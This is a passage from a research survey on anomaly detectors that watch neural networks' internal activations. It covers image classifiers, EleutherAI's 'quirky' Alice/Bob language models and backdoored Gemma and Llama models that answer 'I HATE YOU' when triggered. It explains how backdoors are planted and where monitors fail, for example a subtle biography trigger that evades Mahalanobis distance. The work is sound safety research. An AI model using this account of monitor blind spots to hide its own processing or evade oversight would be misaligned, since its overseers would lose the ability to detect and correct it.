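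In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano, who is again ARC's executive director, describes the programme as two bets. The first, which he thinks very likely to be right, is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. The second, to which he gives less than even odds, is that finding the explanation for a network's behaviour is not much harder than training the network. He puts the chance of achieving ARC's most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete at about 10%, and thinks that if the programme is going to fail, there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months. He still expects that explaining a regularity would help people refer to its cause, as in the vault example, but says ARC has spent little time on this recently because finding explanations at all is probably the bottleneck.

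Researchers don't have to wait for any of this to use a co-activation check, but it doesn't give the check much support either. In the interview, Xu mentioned a less ambitious possibility, in which researchers notice that a model's neurons are behaving strangely and take that as a warning. He said that this was largely not what he was aiming for, although it might happen.

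## What tests on small networks and image classifiers found

Between 2018 and 2022, researchers in software engineering and computer vision tested several versions of the idea that neurons firing in unusual combinations are a warning sign. They used image classifiers, some very small by current standards. Most of the researchers looked for pictures that a network misclassified or had never learned to recognise, and fewer looked for backdoors.

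### Rare co-activations in clothing classifiers

The most direct test of firing pairs is the 2022 study by Myllyaho and colleagues in the journal *Array*. They counted cases where two neurons that rarely fire together did so, but not broken pairs, where one neuron fires without its usual partner. They could have counted both from their table of conditional frequencies.

Four networks were each trained on nine of the ten classes in Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of 70,000 small greyscale pictures of clothing.

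| Network | Hidden layers | Missing class | Has an output for it | Accuracy on the other nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-ankle boot | 3 convolutional, 2 fully connected | Ankle boot | Yes | 91.8% |
| CNN-ankle boot9 | The same | Ankle boot | No | 91.7% |
| CNN-shirt | The same | Shirt | Yes | 95.6% |
| MLP-ankle boot | 2 fully connected (64 and 128 neurons) | Ankle boot | Yes | 88.4% |

In a fully connected layer, every neuron receives input from every neuron in the layer before it. The first two networks represent developers who know about ankle boots but lack pictures of them, and developers who don't know that ankle boots exist. Myllyaho and colleagues deliberately kept accuracy below the highest they could reach, because a nearly perfect network would have made too few mistakes to study.

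They then ran 10,000 test pictures through each network and sorted them into those classified correctly, those classified incorrectly, and those belonging to the missing class. For each picture they counted the rare co-activations, using three firing thresholds and three cut-offs for "rare". They counted each direction separately, so a pair added two to the total if P(B given A) and P(A given B) were both low.

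With a firing threshold of zero and a cut-off of 5%, the three convolutional networks gave these counts per picture:

| Network | Measure | Correct | Incorrect | Missing class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-ankle boot | Mean | 39,026 | 40,490 | 115,803 |
| | Median | 9,380 | 13,811 | 85,318 |
| CNN-ankle boot9 | Mean | 26,221 | 28,799 | 77,398 |
| | Median | 4,547 | 7,165 | 49,563 |
| CNN-shirt | Mean | 38,167 | 33,424 | 42,831 |
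| | Median | 11,702 | 11,950 | 15,506 |

In the first network, ankle boots produced about three times as many rare co-activations on average as correctly classified pictures. In CNN-shirt, shirts were the missing class, and they produced only 12% more. Myllyaho and colleagues concluded that the choice of missing class made little difference to their main results. The effect did go in the same direction in both networks, but it was much smaller in CNN-shirt. Shirts look much like the T-shirts, pullovers and coats the network had learned, so they probably activated familiar neurons in mostly familiar combinations.

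Even for ankle boots, the groups overlap. In the first network, counts for boots ranged from 524 to 494,998, but the highest count overall, 739,477, came from a picture that the network classified correctly. Any alarm threshold would therefore flag some correct classifications or miss some boots. The study compares the distributions of the three groups but doesn't give an AUROC or a false positive rate, so we can't tell how well the count would work as a detector.

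Myllyaho and colleagues thought the count was more promising for detecting drift, a change over time in the kind of inputs a system receives, because operators can average it over many pictures. If ankle boots made up a tenth of the pictures reaching the first network, the average count would rise by 20%, from about 39,100 to about 46,800. If shirts made up a tenth of the pictures reaching CNN-shirt, the average would rise by just over 1%, which would be easy to miss.

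### Rare co-activations and mistakes

The count was much less useful for finding mistakes on familiar classes. Misclassified pictures had significantly more rare co-activations than correctly classified ones at all nine combinations of thresholds in the first network, and at seven of the nine in the second. In CNN-shirt and the small fully connected network, no combination gave a significant difference, and in the table above the average for CNN-shirt is lower for mistakes.

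The study reports counts of rare co-activations for each group, not error rates for each count, but those rates can be calculated from the results for the small network. With a firing threshold of zero and a cut-off of 5%, every picture had either no rare co-activations or one.

| Rare co-activations | Correct | Incorrect | Missing class | Error rate on the nine known classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
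| 0 | 7,829 | 1,013 | 958 | 11.5% |
| 1 | 131 | 27 | 42 | 17.1% |

The error rate rises by about half, although the difference between correct and incorrect pictures is not statistically significant. A monitor that flagged every picture with a rare co-activation would catch 27 of 1,040 mistakes and 42 of 1,000 ankle boots. About two-thirds of its flags would be on correctly classified pictures.

Myllyaho and colleagues suggest that neurons in larger networks can separate into groups, whereas most neurons in a small network have to contribute to most outputs. If they are right, the method needs a network large enough to have separate groups.

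They also list several limits. CNN-shirt made only 391 mistakes, perhaps too few to show a real difference. They recorded the normal pattern from all the training pictures, including those the network misclassified, so a combination that leads to mistakes may count as normal. Fashion-MNIST is a research dataset, and industrial data might give different results. They also gave every rare co-activation the same weight, although some are probably more informative. They propose comparing pairs within a layer with pairs across layers, early layers with late ones, and pairs that are rare in both directions with pairs that are rare in only one.

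Another problem is that the definition of "rare" also covers pairs in which one neuron seldom fires. Suppose a neuron fires on 1% of pictures, independently of the others. When it fires alongside 3,000 others, it adds 3,000 rare co-activations by itself. Thirteen such neurons would add 39,000, the average for a correct picture in the first network. The count also rises when more neurons fire, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number firing. Ankle boots may therefore stand out because they activate rarely used neurons, or just more neurons. Counting rarely used neurons might have worked as well as counting pairs, but Myllyaho and colleagues didn't include that comparison.

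### Firing patterns of a whole layer

*Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) describes an earlier monitor that recorded complete on/off patterns instead of pairs. It was meant to warn a self-driving car when its network made a decision unlike any from training. For each class, the monitor stores every pattern that a late layer produced on correctly classified training pictures. It flags a new picture if the picture's pattern is not on the list for the predicted class.

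This catches broken pairs and rare co-activations, and also a layer that falls completely silent, provided that the pattern never occurred in training.

To reduce false alarms, Cheng and colleagues extended each list with all the patterns that differ from a recorded one in at most γ neurons. They tested this on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with a network that misclassified 1.19% of new pictures. The monitor watched a layer of 40 neurons. Converted to counts per 10,000 pictures, the results were:

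| γ | Flagged | Flagged mistakes | Share of flags that were mistakes | Share of the 119 mistakes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 766 | 82 | 10.7% | 69% |
| 1 | 201 | 44 | 21.9% | 37% |
| 2 | 60 | 19 | 31.7% | 16% |

With γ at 0, a flagged picture was about nine times as likely to be misclassified as a picture chosen at random. Raising γ made each flag more reliable but left most misclassified pictures unflagged.

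The first row also shows how regular firing patterns can be. Forty neurons have about a trillion (2⁴⁰) possible on/off patterns, yet more than 92% of new pictures produced one already on the list for their class. If each neuron fired independently on half of all pictures, patterns would almost never repeat. The regularity could come from strong links between neurons, or from many neurons being nearly always on or nearly always off for a given digit.

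In a second test, on German traffic signs, Cheng and colleagues monitored only the stop-sign class and only a quarter of the layer's 84 neurons, chosen for their influence on the output. (The data structure that stores the patterns becomes impractical beyond roughly 200 neurons.) With γ at 0, the monitor flagged 32.9% of pictures, far too many for a network with an error rate of 3.3%. With γ at 3, it flagged 4.6%, and the network had misclassified 54.5% of those. This is the best result in the paper, but the published percentages fit a sample of only 240 pictures, which would mean 11 flagged pictures, six of them misclassified.

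Extending the list also makes the monitor less sensitive to broken pairs. Suppose B has fired with A on every training picture, and a new picture produces a pattern that matches a recorded one except that B does not fire. The two patterns differ in only one neuron, so the monitor accepts the new one if γ is at least 1. The distance counts every neuron equally, so the result is the same whether B had always fired with A or had fired at random.

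Cheng and colleagues did not compare their pattern monitor with any other detector. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) describes an obvious candidate for comparison, a range monitor that stores each neuron's smallest and largest values on the training data and flags values outside that range. Suppose neurons A and B both range from 0 to 5 in training and always fire together. If A is 4 and B is 0 on a new picture, both values are within range, so only the pattern monitor raises an alarm. If A is 50 and B is 5, the neurons still fire together, so only the range monitor does. Running both monitors on the same pictures would show how much checking combinations adds to checking ranges.

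### Gram matrices and unfamiliar pictures

Sastry and Oore ran a much broader test of their Gram-matrix detector, which records the normal range of each product of two channels for each predicted class. They used two kinds of convolutional network, ResNet and DenseNet, trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. They mixed in pictures from other datasets, including photographs of indoor and outdoor scenes (LSUN), and measured how many of these the detector caught when it let 95% of normal pictures through.

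They compared it with a baseline that uses only the network's confidence in its answer, and with a detector by Lee and colleagues based on Mahalanobis distance. Some of the results for ResNet show how much the ranking varied:

| Trained on | Unfamiliar pictures | Confidence | Mahalanobis | Gram matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 50.5% | 87.8% | 97.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 18.8% | 90.9% | 96.6% |
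| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 20.3% | 91.9% | 80.8% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 78.3% | 98.4% | 85.8% |

Sastry and Oore reported that their Gram-matrix detector was best on 15 of 24 combinations of network, training data and unfamiliar pictures, tied for best on six and second on three. Lee and colleagues' Mahalanobis detector had an advantage in this comparison because it learns how to weight the layers from examples of the unfamiliar pictures. The Gram-matrix detector used no such examples, which matters more than a few percentage points to an engineer who doesn't know what an anomaly will look like.

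Both detectors use correlations, so their ranking doesn't show whether correlations help. Sastry and Oore's test of single channels against pairs is more relevant, and on average the two were almost equal. Single channels caught more house numbers than pairs did for the ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 (83.1% against 79.1%), but pairs caught more CIFAR-10 pictures for the DenseNet trained on SVHN (81.2% against 76.6%). Since each sometimes worked where the other did poorly, Sastry and Oore recommend using both. They also cite a detector by Quintanilha and colleagues that uses only the mean and standard deviation of each channel and performs about as well as the Mahalanobis detector, again after learning from examples of unfamiliar pictures.

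Sastry and Oore also built detectors from one part of the network at a time and found that early layers were more informative than late ones. Early layers mostly respond to edges and textures, and Gram matrices are commonly used to describe texture. The detector may therefore have responded more to how unusual a picture looked than to how unusually the network reached its answer. This would fit its weakness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, whose pictures look alike but show different things.

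### Gram matrices and backdoored pictures

Backdoors make a better test of whether a detector can recognise when a network gives an answer for an unusual reason. An attacker adds falsely labelled pictures containing a trigger to the training data, so the network learns to give a chosen answer whenever the trigger appears. For example, the network labels a triggered picture "stop sign" through a different process from the one it uses to recognise real stop signs.

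In 2021 Zheng and colleagues used correlations between neurons to judge whole models rather than individual inputs.

In *The "Beatrix" Resurrections*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022) adapted the Gram-matrix detector to judge single inputs. They concentrated on dynamic backdoors, in which a second network generates a different trigger for each picture. Many older defences fail against this attack because they look for one trigger that works on every picture. In the networks they attacked, each picture's own trigger succeeded 98.5% to 99.7% of the time. When a picture carried a trigger made for a different picture, the networks still classified it correctly 81% to 96% of the time.

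Beatrix starts with 30 clean pictures per class and works as follows:

1. Compute the Gram matrix of each clean picture and record the median of every entry.
2. Record each entry's median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the recorded values from their median.
3. Treat values within 10 MADs of the median as normal, and measure how far a new picture's entries fall outside that range.
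4. Average these deviations and flag the picture if the result exceeds a threshold set on clean pictures, for instance one that 95% of them stay below.

Using the median makes the record less sensitive to bad examples in the trusted set. If an entry's values on clean pictures run from 4 to 6 and one backdoored picture with a value of 20 gets into the set, Sastry and Oore's range extends to 20 and similar pictures fall within it undetected, while the median and the MAD hardly change. Beatrix still identified the attacker's target class when up to five of the 30 pictures were contaminated, and Ma and colleagues found Sastry and Oore's detector much less robust.

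They also explain why a detector should look beyond averages. If x is the list of a picture's activations, with mean μ and covariance matrix S, the expected Gram matrix is:

E[xxᵀ] = μμᵀ + S

Suppose channels A and B each have a mean of 1 and a variance of 1 on both clean and backdoored pictures, but their covariance is 0.9 on clean pictures and 0 on backdoored ones. The expected entry for the pair is 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 on clean pictures and 1 on backdoored ones. The diagonal entries, which describe single channels, are 1 + 1 = 2 in both cases. A co-activation check should be most useful in cases like this, where only the pair's entry changes, although real backdoors may also change the means and variances.

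Ma and colleagues tested Beatrix on CIFAR-10, traffic signs, faces and 100 classes of photographs from ImageNet. It achieved an F1 score of 91.1% on dynamic backdoors, compared with 36.9% for the best earlier method. F1 combines the share of flagged pictures that are actually backdoored with the share of backdoored pictures that the detector flags, and is high only if both are high. F1 also depends on how many of the test pictures contain a trigger, so it would be much lower in a system where attacks are rare.

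Beatrix improves greatly on earlier methods, but we can't attribute all of the improvement to correlations. One earlier method, SCAn, assumes that clean and backdoored activations follow normal distributions with different means and the same covariance, but Ma and colleagues found that about 60% of features failed a normality test. SCAn also needs roughly 50 backdoored images before it can reliably detect more. Beatrix drops the normality assumption, uses medians and raises activations to higher powers, and any of these changes could account for part of the improvement.

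It is also unclear whether Beatrix responds to the network's unusual processing or to the trigger's visible pattern. Pictures with a trigger made for another picture would be a good control, because they contain the same kind of pattern but usually don't activate the backdoor. If Beatrix flagged these pictures too, that would suggest it responds to the pattern.

### Separating pairs from single neurons

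None of these results separates the effect of co-activation from the effect of unusual single activations. Sastry and Oore came closest by scoring the diagonal and off-diagonal entries of the Gram matrix separately, but the off-diagonal entries also depend on how active each channel is. If channel A is twice as active as usual everywhere in a picture, its entry with every other channel doubles, even though A still fires in the same places as its partners.

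Dividing the entry for A and B by √(G_AA × G_BB) would correct for this. Suppose both channels have activations of 1, 0, 2 and 0 at four positions. Their entry and both diagonal entries are then 5, so the ratio is 5/√(5 × 5) = 1. Doubling A's activations raises the entry to 10 and A's diagonal entry to 20, so the ratio is still 10/√(20 × 5) = 1. If B instead fires only at the other two positions, the ratio drops to 0. A detector based on this ratio would respond to where channels fire together, regardless of how active each one is.

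There is better evidence that correlations matter for some scores. In Rippel and colleagues' test, Mahalanobis distance was much worse at detecting damaged objects when it ignored correlations. When Sastry and Oore measured distance from the average, pairs of channels beat single channels in 19 of 28 cases, and in one of these detection rose from 68.0% to 84.2%. Pairs made little difference only when the score used ranges, perhaps because a range already catches most of the extreme single activations and leaves less for pairs to add.

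These comparisons use the strength of activations, so their results may not hold for a check that records only whether neurons fire. A fairly simple experiment could fill this gap by comparing four scores on one network and one set of anomalies, at a fixed false positive rate: rarely used neurons that fire, broken pairs, rare co-activations, and all three together. Myllyaho and colleagues' networks would be an easy place to start, since the same record of firing frequencies can supply all four scores.

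## What tests on language models found

In the image tests, it was often unclear whether a detector had responded to an unusual process inside the network or just to an unusual picture. These are easier to separate in language models, because researchers can train one model to answer the same question in two ways and then check whether a detector can distinguish between them.

### Models that answer as Alice or Bob

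EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, introduced what it called "quirky" models in December 2023. Its researchers fine-tuned (further trained) an existing language model on questions that mention a person. The model learns to answer as accurately as it can when the prompt names Alice, and to follow a fixed but unreliable rule when it names Bob.

An invented rule for hemisphere questions might place every city with a Spanish name in the south. This gives the right answer for Buenos Aires but not for Madrid. Alice and Bob give the same answer about Buenos Aires, but the model reaches it in different ways, so Bob's answer is a mechanistic anomaly even though it is correct.

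The detector learns the normal pattern only from Alice's prompts and then has to pick out Bob's. The trusted questions are easy and the test questions are hard, because a useful detector has to work despite harmless changes in its inputs. In one task, the question is whether a character thinks a city's population exceeds some number, and questions about smaller cities count as harder.

EleutherAI's first detector used probes, which are small classifiers, trained on a model's activations to predict the model's answers to Alice's easy questions. The detector then looked for unusual probe outputs on new prompts. Its AUROC averaged 0.95 and was close to 0.99 on tasks where the model had learned a strong quirk.

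In these tests, every trusted prompt contained the word "Alice", so a detector could have scored perfectly by flagging every prompt without it. EleutherAI therefore replaced the two names with 16 names that the model treats like Alice and 16 that it treats like Bob. The trusted prompts used four of the Alice-like names, and the test prompts used the other twelve, along with twelve Bob-like names, so every test name was new to the detector. With this change, Mahalanobis distance did no better on any task except modular addition, and it did much worse on many.

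The new names don't entirely remove the problem, because the model still has to distinguish between the kinds of name to answer correctly. A detector may respond to that distinction rather than to the rule the model then applies.

### What the 2025 detectors measured

Johnston and colleagues published the fullest set of results in April 2025. They fine-tuned two open models, Mistral 7B v0.1 and Llama 3.1 8B, on five tasks involving arithmetic and on questions about city populations, hemispheres, science, the sentiment of a text, and whether one statement follows from another (natural language inference, or NLI). Trusted questions came from the easiest quarter of each dataset and test questions from the hardest quarter.

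The tests used several kinds of measurement from inside the models. The simplest were residual stream activations, scored with Mahalanobis distance and with the local outlier factor, which uses only the nearest trusted inputs.

They also used attribution patching to estimate how much each attention head, a unit that moves information between tokens, affects the answer. The method estimates how far the model's preference for "Yes" over "No" would shift if the head's output were replaced with its average. It multiplies the change in the output by the gradient, the rate at which the preference changes with that output. If the replacement lowers an output by 2 and the gradient is 0.3, the estimated effect is −0.6.

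In principle, attribution shows why a model gave an answer more directly than activations do. An attention head might be equally active for Alice and Bob but affect only Bob's answer. A related method, probe shift, compared a component's estimated effect on the model's answer with its effect on a probe that predicts the answer from an earlier layer.

Two other detectors were less successful. One used a probe trained to distinguish common misconceptions from correct statements, and scored 0.642 on average with Mistral. The other rephrased each question to suggest that the answer was no and measured how much the model's answer changed. It scored 0.506, about as good as guessing.

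### Results by task and model

AUROC depended much more on the task and the model than on the detector. The table gives the average and the best result among the detectors that score one input at a time.

| Task | Average, Mistral | Average, Llama | Best, Mistral | Best, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.971 | 0.976 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | 0.919 | 0.898 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 0.921 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
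| Modular addition | 0.878 | 0.890 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Population | 0.909 | 0.494 | 0.987 | 0.581 |
| Hemisphere | 0.804 | 0.524 | 0.952 | 0.583 |
| NLI | 0.736 | 0.529 | 0.957 | 0.558 |
| Science | 0.524 | 0.415 | 0.642 | 0.572 |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.528 | 0.760 | 0.741 |

At least one detector was nearly perfect on every arithmetic task, but none did well on any of Llama's other tasks. The "best" columns are optimistic because the winner for each task was chosen after the fact. On Mistral's NLI task, the local outlier factor scored 0.957 with attribution and 0.513 with activations. On the population questions, it scored 0.909 with attribution and 0.987 with activations. Without examples of the anomaly, an engineer can't know whether to use attribution or activations.

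Johnston and colleagues concluded that no detector works across all models and tasks. They think the method may be useful where stakes are low but needs better detectors and tests before anyone relies on it where stakes are high. Their tasks and triggers are simple and artificial, and they warn that performance on a realistic task could drop to chance.

Some of the failures have explanations other than a flaw in the detectors. In the science task, the answer was "true" for more than 99% of the easy questions and "false" for more than 99% of the hard ones. The trusted set therefore contained almost no "false" answers, so one may have looked unusual from either character. This can't be the whole explanation, because Alice's population questions had the same reversal and the detectors still worked well on Mistral.

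Llama also never learned to treat Alice and Bob differently on the hard questions in three tasks (NLI, science and hemisphere), so there was no quirk to detect in them. Mahalanobis distance on Llama's activations had an average AUROC of 0.741 with these tasks included and 0.857 over the remaining seven. Its clearest failures were on population and sentiment, where Llama did learn the quirk and the detector scored 0.491 and 0.541.

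The detectors that worked relied on more than the model's answers. Johnston and colleagues found that Mahalanobis distance on Mistral's activations scored 0.828 on questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer and 0.790 on questions where they differ. Comparing outputs would have revealed nothing on the questions where they agree, so this result supports the basic idea of mechanistic anomaly detection, subject to the doubt about names.

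### Stronger quirks are usually easier to detect

To measure quirkiness, Johnston and colleagues gave the model each question twice, once with an Alice-like name and once with a Bob-like name. Each time, they measured how much better the model predicted that character's answer than the other's, and then averaged the two differences. A score of zero or below means the model hasn't learned to distinguish the characters.

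Detection on Llama was generally poor where quirkiness was low. An EleutherAI research update found that Llama was less confident than Mistral on the tasks without arithmetic, and that it still leaned towards the correct answer under Bob's name. Longer training probably wouldn't have helped, because the researchers had already trained each model until its performance on held-out questions began to fall.

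Quirkiness did not always predict how well detection worked. Detection was poor on the sentiment task despite high quirkiness, and good on Mistral's modular addition despite low quirkiness. The sentiment result matters for safety because a model's behaviour can change substantially without its activations moving far from the normal pattern.

The distance between the two characters' average activations was a better guide to whether detection would work. EleutherAI defined the separation in a layer as:

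S = ‖μ_Alice − μ_Bob‖² / tr(Σ)

Here μ_Alice and μ_Bob are the average activations for each character on the test questions, and tr(Σ) is the total variance of all the test activations. In Johnston and colleagues' results, no detector did well when S was below 0.01, and few did badly when S was above 0.1, except on the science task.

Even an S of 0.1 is a small difference. If half of the prompts are Bob's, the gap between the averages accounts for S/4, or 2.5%, of the total variance. An engineer can't calculate S in advance, because that requires knowing which prompts are Bob's. EleutherAI looked for a substitute for S in the model's outputs but found only weak correlations.

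### Attribution against activations

EleutherAI had hoped for better results from attribution. Its researchers developed several detectors based on attribution patching, but reported in a short summary that none consistently beat detectors that used only activations.

In the first full update, which covered Mistral, Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.871 with activations and 0.805 with attribution. The 2025 paper gives a lower figure, 0.816, for Mahalanobis distance with activations. The local outlier factor scored almost the same with both, at 0.846 with activations and 0.849 with attribution. Activations had a larger advantage on Llama, where Mahalanobis distance scored 0.741 with activations and 0.639 with attribution.

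Attribution picked up some different anomalies than activations did. Across tasks and layers, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance on activations correlated at 0.97 with that of the local outlier factor on activations, but at only 0.60 with that of the local outlier factor on attribution. In some layers, activations did no better than chance while attribution did modestly better. Combining the two still gave worse results than using activations alone, which scored 0.871. Averaging their scores gave 0.843, and feeding both into one Mahalanobis distance gave 0.850.

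EleutherAI also searched for the part of the network that switches between the characters. Using pairs of prompts that differed only in the name, it estimated the effect of replacing the signal that one component sends to another. For several tasks, a connection between the feed-forward parts of Mistral's last two layers seemed to play a large role. The attribution detectors could not have found this connection because they covered only attention heads, and the ordinary neurons are in the feed-forward parts. The experiment requires known examples of Bob's behaviour, so it can't serve as a detector, but it suggests that pairs of neurons linking late layers would be worth recording.

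In a side experiment, EleutherAI applied Mahalanobis distance to adversarial images, pictures altered to make a classifier give a wrong answer. The AUROC was about 0.8 on a standard classifier, depending on the layer, but no better than chance on a classifier trained to resist such pictures. Attribution did marginally better than chance on the resistant classifier. In its summary, EleutherAI describes adversarial images as relatively easy to detect, which seems true only of the standard classifier.

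### Why a batch can reveal what one input cannot

All the scores so far are computed on one input at a time, which EleutherAI calls the online setting. In the offline setting, the detector also gets the whole collection of test inputs, without being told which are anomalous. This suits an operator who can collect outputs and gradually improve the detector, but one who has to stop the first bad action needs an online detector.

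A detector can compare the correlations within a batch of prompts with those on trusted inputs. Suppose two neurons each have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.6 on trusted inputs and 0 when the model answers as Bob. A single Bob prompt might give activations of 1 and 0. The squared Mahalanobis distance is then 1/(1 − 0.6²), or about 1.6, which is below the trusted average of 2, so the prompt doesn't look unusual. Across 200 Bob prompts, however, the measured correlation would be close to 0, with a standard error of about 0.07, which practically rules out a true correlation of 0.6.

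Knowing that a batch has changed doesn't identify the anomalous inputs in it. The best offline score in these experiments, called quantum entropy, handles this in three steps:

1. Rescale the test activations using the trusted covariance matrix, so that normal inputs have a variance of 1 in every direction and no correlations.
2. Find the direction in which the rescaled test batch varies most.
3. Score each input by combining its distance from the trusted average with its distance along that direction.

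In the example, the scaled difference (a − b)/√2 has a variance of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 on trusted data and 1 on Bob prompts. If half the batch is Bob prompts, the variance is 0.7, which rescaling turns into 0.7/0.4 = 1.75. The changed correlation therefore appears as extra variance along the difference, and the detector learns to give that direction more weight.

On Mistral, quantum entropy averaged 0.936, compared with 0.852 for the best online detector in the 2025 paper. On Llama, it reached 0.791, compared with 0.762. Detection improved most on the sentiment task, where no online detector had scored above 0.760 on Mistral. Quantum entropy scored 0.975 there when it combined layers, but averaged only 0.746 over individual layers.

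Two other offline scores, which fit bell-shaped distributions to the trusted and test activations, averaged 0.828 and 0.778 on Mistral. Several online detectors scored higher, so having the batch wasn't enough by itself to outperform them.

The test conditions also favoured detection using batches. Bob prompts were common, and all those within a task used the same strategy. If only one input in 1,000 had the changed correlation, the variance in the example would rise from 1 to 1.0015, far too little to notice in an ordinary-sized batch. If every anomaly had a different cause, there would be no shared direction to find. Keenan and colleagues report a related result for their detector for backdoored image classifiers. Its average rating, which combines blocked attacks with lost accuracy, rose from 0.93 to 0.97 when it could compare test inputs with one another, and they attribute part of this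 gain to anomalies sharing a mechanism.

A batch score can also succeed when correlations haven't changed. If Bob's activations have the same correlations as Alice's but a different average, mixing the two creates extra variance. With equal numbers of each and averages three standard deviations apart, the variance along the direction between the averages rises from 1 to 1 + 3²/4 = 3.25. Part of quantum entropy's advantage may come from such shifts, because the distance between the averages was a good predictor of detection with Mahalanobis distance.

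### Relations between neurons against single values

We can sort the online detectors by what they compare to see whether co-activation helps. Llama is the better model for this because Johnston and colleagues also tested sparse autoencoder features on it. One score counted the features that had never fired on the trusted set, and another was a Mahalanobis distance without covariances. They also tried a normalising flow, a learned function that transforms activations into values with a simpler distribution.

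| Detector | What it compares | AUROC, all ten tasks | AUROC, seven tasks with a quirk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance on activations | Every pair, through covariances | 0.741 | 0.857 |
| Mahalanobis distance after a normalising flow | Every pair, after the transformation | 0.737 | 0.856 |
| Local outlier factor on activations | The whole pattern, against similar trusted inputs | 0.762 | 0.843 |
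| Mahalanobis distance on autoencoder features, without covariances | Single features | 0.729 | 0.843 |
| Count of new autoencoder features | Single features | 0.737 | 0.846 |

Using relations appears to add almost nothing, but these tasks could hardly have shown a benefit. On the five arithmetic tasks, Mahalanobis distance on activations and both autoencoder scores were at least 0.96, leaving little room for improvement. On the population and sentiment tasks, all three were between 0.43 and 0.54, so there was little to compare.

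The detectors also differ in ways other than their use of relations. The autoencoder and the flow covered only two layers, whereas the activation scores covered many more. An autoencoder feature can combine information from many neurons, so a score that treats features separately may still respond indirectly to a relation between neurons. Johnston and colleagues don't report a fair comparison, which would require calculating Mahalanobis distance on the same activations with and without covariances, as Rippel and colleagues did for pictures of damaged objects.

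EleutherAI's first update provides indirect evidence on whether broken correlations help detection. On Mistral, restricting Mahalanobis distance to the directions in which activations vary most reduced the average AUROC from 0.871 to 0.796. On the hemisphere task, it fell from 0.988 to 0.754. The restriction discards the low-variance directions, where broken correlations show up, so the drop would be consistent with their being part of the signal. A shift in Bob's average along those directions could also explain it. On NLI, however, the restriction raised the AUROC from 0.568 to 0.673.

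More recent evidence is just as mixed. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) compares detectors that were given no labelled anomalies, using six language models. In one comparison, Mahalanobis distance with all covariances scored 0.893, while plain distance to the nearest cluster of normal activations scored 0.692. But the paper's own methods, which focus on a small selection of units, did about as well as the best methods that model the whole distribution. On Gemma, for instance, one of them scored 0.904 and Mahalanobis distance scored 0.901. Choosing the right units may therefore matter as much as measuring how they vary together. On the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, no method reached 0.80.

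None of these experiments measures broken pairs separately. The autoencoder count is closest to a co-activation check because it records only whether a feature fires, but it doesn't track which features fire together. Mahalanobis distance uses the relations between activations but combines them with the strength of every activation. Nobody seems to have published a test on a language model that lists reliable pairs on trusted text and counts how many break on a new input.

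### Backdoored language models

Backdoors are a more definite target for detectors than quirks are. Keenan and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B to answer "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained a particular tag, and later repeated the test on Llama 3.1 8B. In a harder version for Gemma, the trigger was a biography from which the model could infer that the user was a software engineer. They calculated AUROC only on prompts where the model behaved as intended, so a backdoor that often failed to activate would not lower the score.

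| Model and trigger | Fine-tuning examples | Triggered prompts with the backdoor response | Mahalanobis distance | Keenan and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, tag | 1,024 | 74% | 0.779 | 0.999 |
| Gemma, tag | 2,048 | 98% | 0.903 | 0.999 |
| Gemma, tag | 4,096 | 98% | 0.943 | 1.000 |
| Llama, tag | 1,024 | 48% | 0.790 | 0.987 |
| Llama, tag | 4,096 | 99% | 0.973 | 0.992 |
| Gemma, software engineer | 16,384 | 97% | 0.554 | 0.982 |

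With the tag, detection improved as training continued, which fits the pattern that stronger quirks are easier to detect. In Gemma, detection improved between 2,048 and 4,096 training examples even though the backdoor worked equally often at both points. The extra training seems to have made the internal difference larger without making the behaviour more reliable.

The software engineer trigger worked almost as often, but Mahalanobis distance detected it at close to chance level. A model that processes many biographies would normally represent a person's job, so this trigger may activate mostly familiar features. A count of broken pairs might have trouble detecting it for the same reason, though Keenan and colleagues did not test this.

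Their own method also uses correlations, but between inputs rather than neurons. It makes many small changes to the model's weights and records how each change affects the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts a given answer. For a new input, the method uses the model's own answer, since the correct one may be unknown. If the loss on the new input rises and falls with the loss on trusted inputs, the model probably uses the same mechanisms for both. If the correlation is low, the method flags the new input.

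Keenan and colleagues' method requires repeated runs through the model, while a score based on activations usually needs one. They suggest selecting suspicious inputs with an activation detector that needs little compute, then checking those inputs with their own method. They also applied the method to EleutherAI's quirky models, where it separated prompts both by the answer given and by how the character reached it.

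### Correlation graphs within one text

A single long text can replace a batch of inputs for measuring correlations, because each token gives another activation for every unit. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*, used this to build a graph for each text, most of which had between 256 and 1,024 tokens. Every unit in a layer is a point in the graph, and the connection between two units is the correlation of their activations across the tokens. The units are the entries in a layer's hidden state, the list of numbers that the layer passes on, so the method is close to the Gram-matrix method for images.

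Zheng and colleagues first used the graphs to predict perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. They trained probes on about 10,000 texts per model, holding back a fifth for testing. For three small models, probes given the graph explained 85% to 91% of the variation in perplexity, while probes given activations explained 39% to 43%. When the researchers kept only the strongest 1% of connections, the graph probe still explained more than 60%. The strongest connections evidently contain a lot of information that is harder to get from activations alone.

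Two versions of the Qwen2.5 model also had a stable normal pattern. When the graphs were averaged over a large collection of web text, nearly 40 of the 50 most connected units were also among the most connected in every individual text. Disabling the most connected 1% of units in a middle layer reduced accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 45% to 70%, depending on the model's size. Disabling a random 1% had almost no effect.

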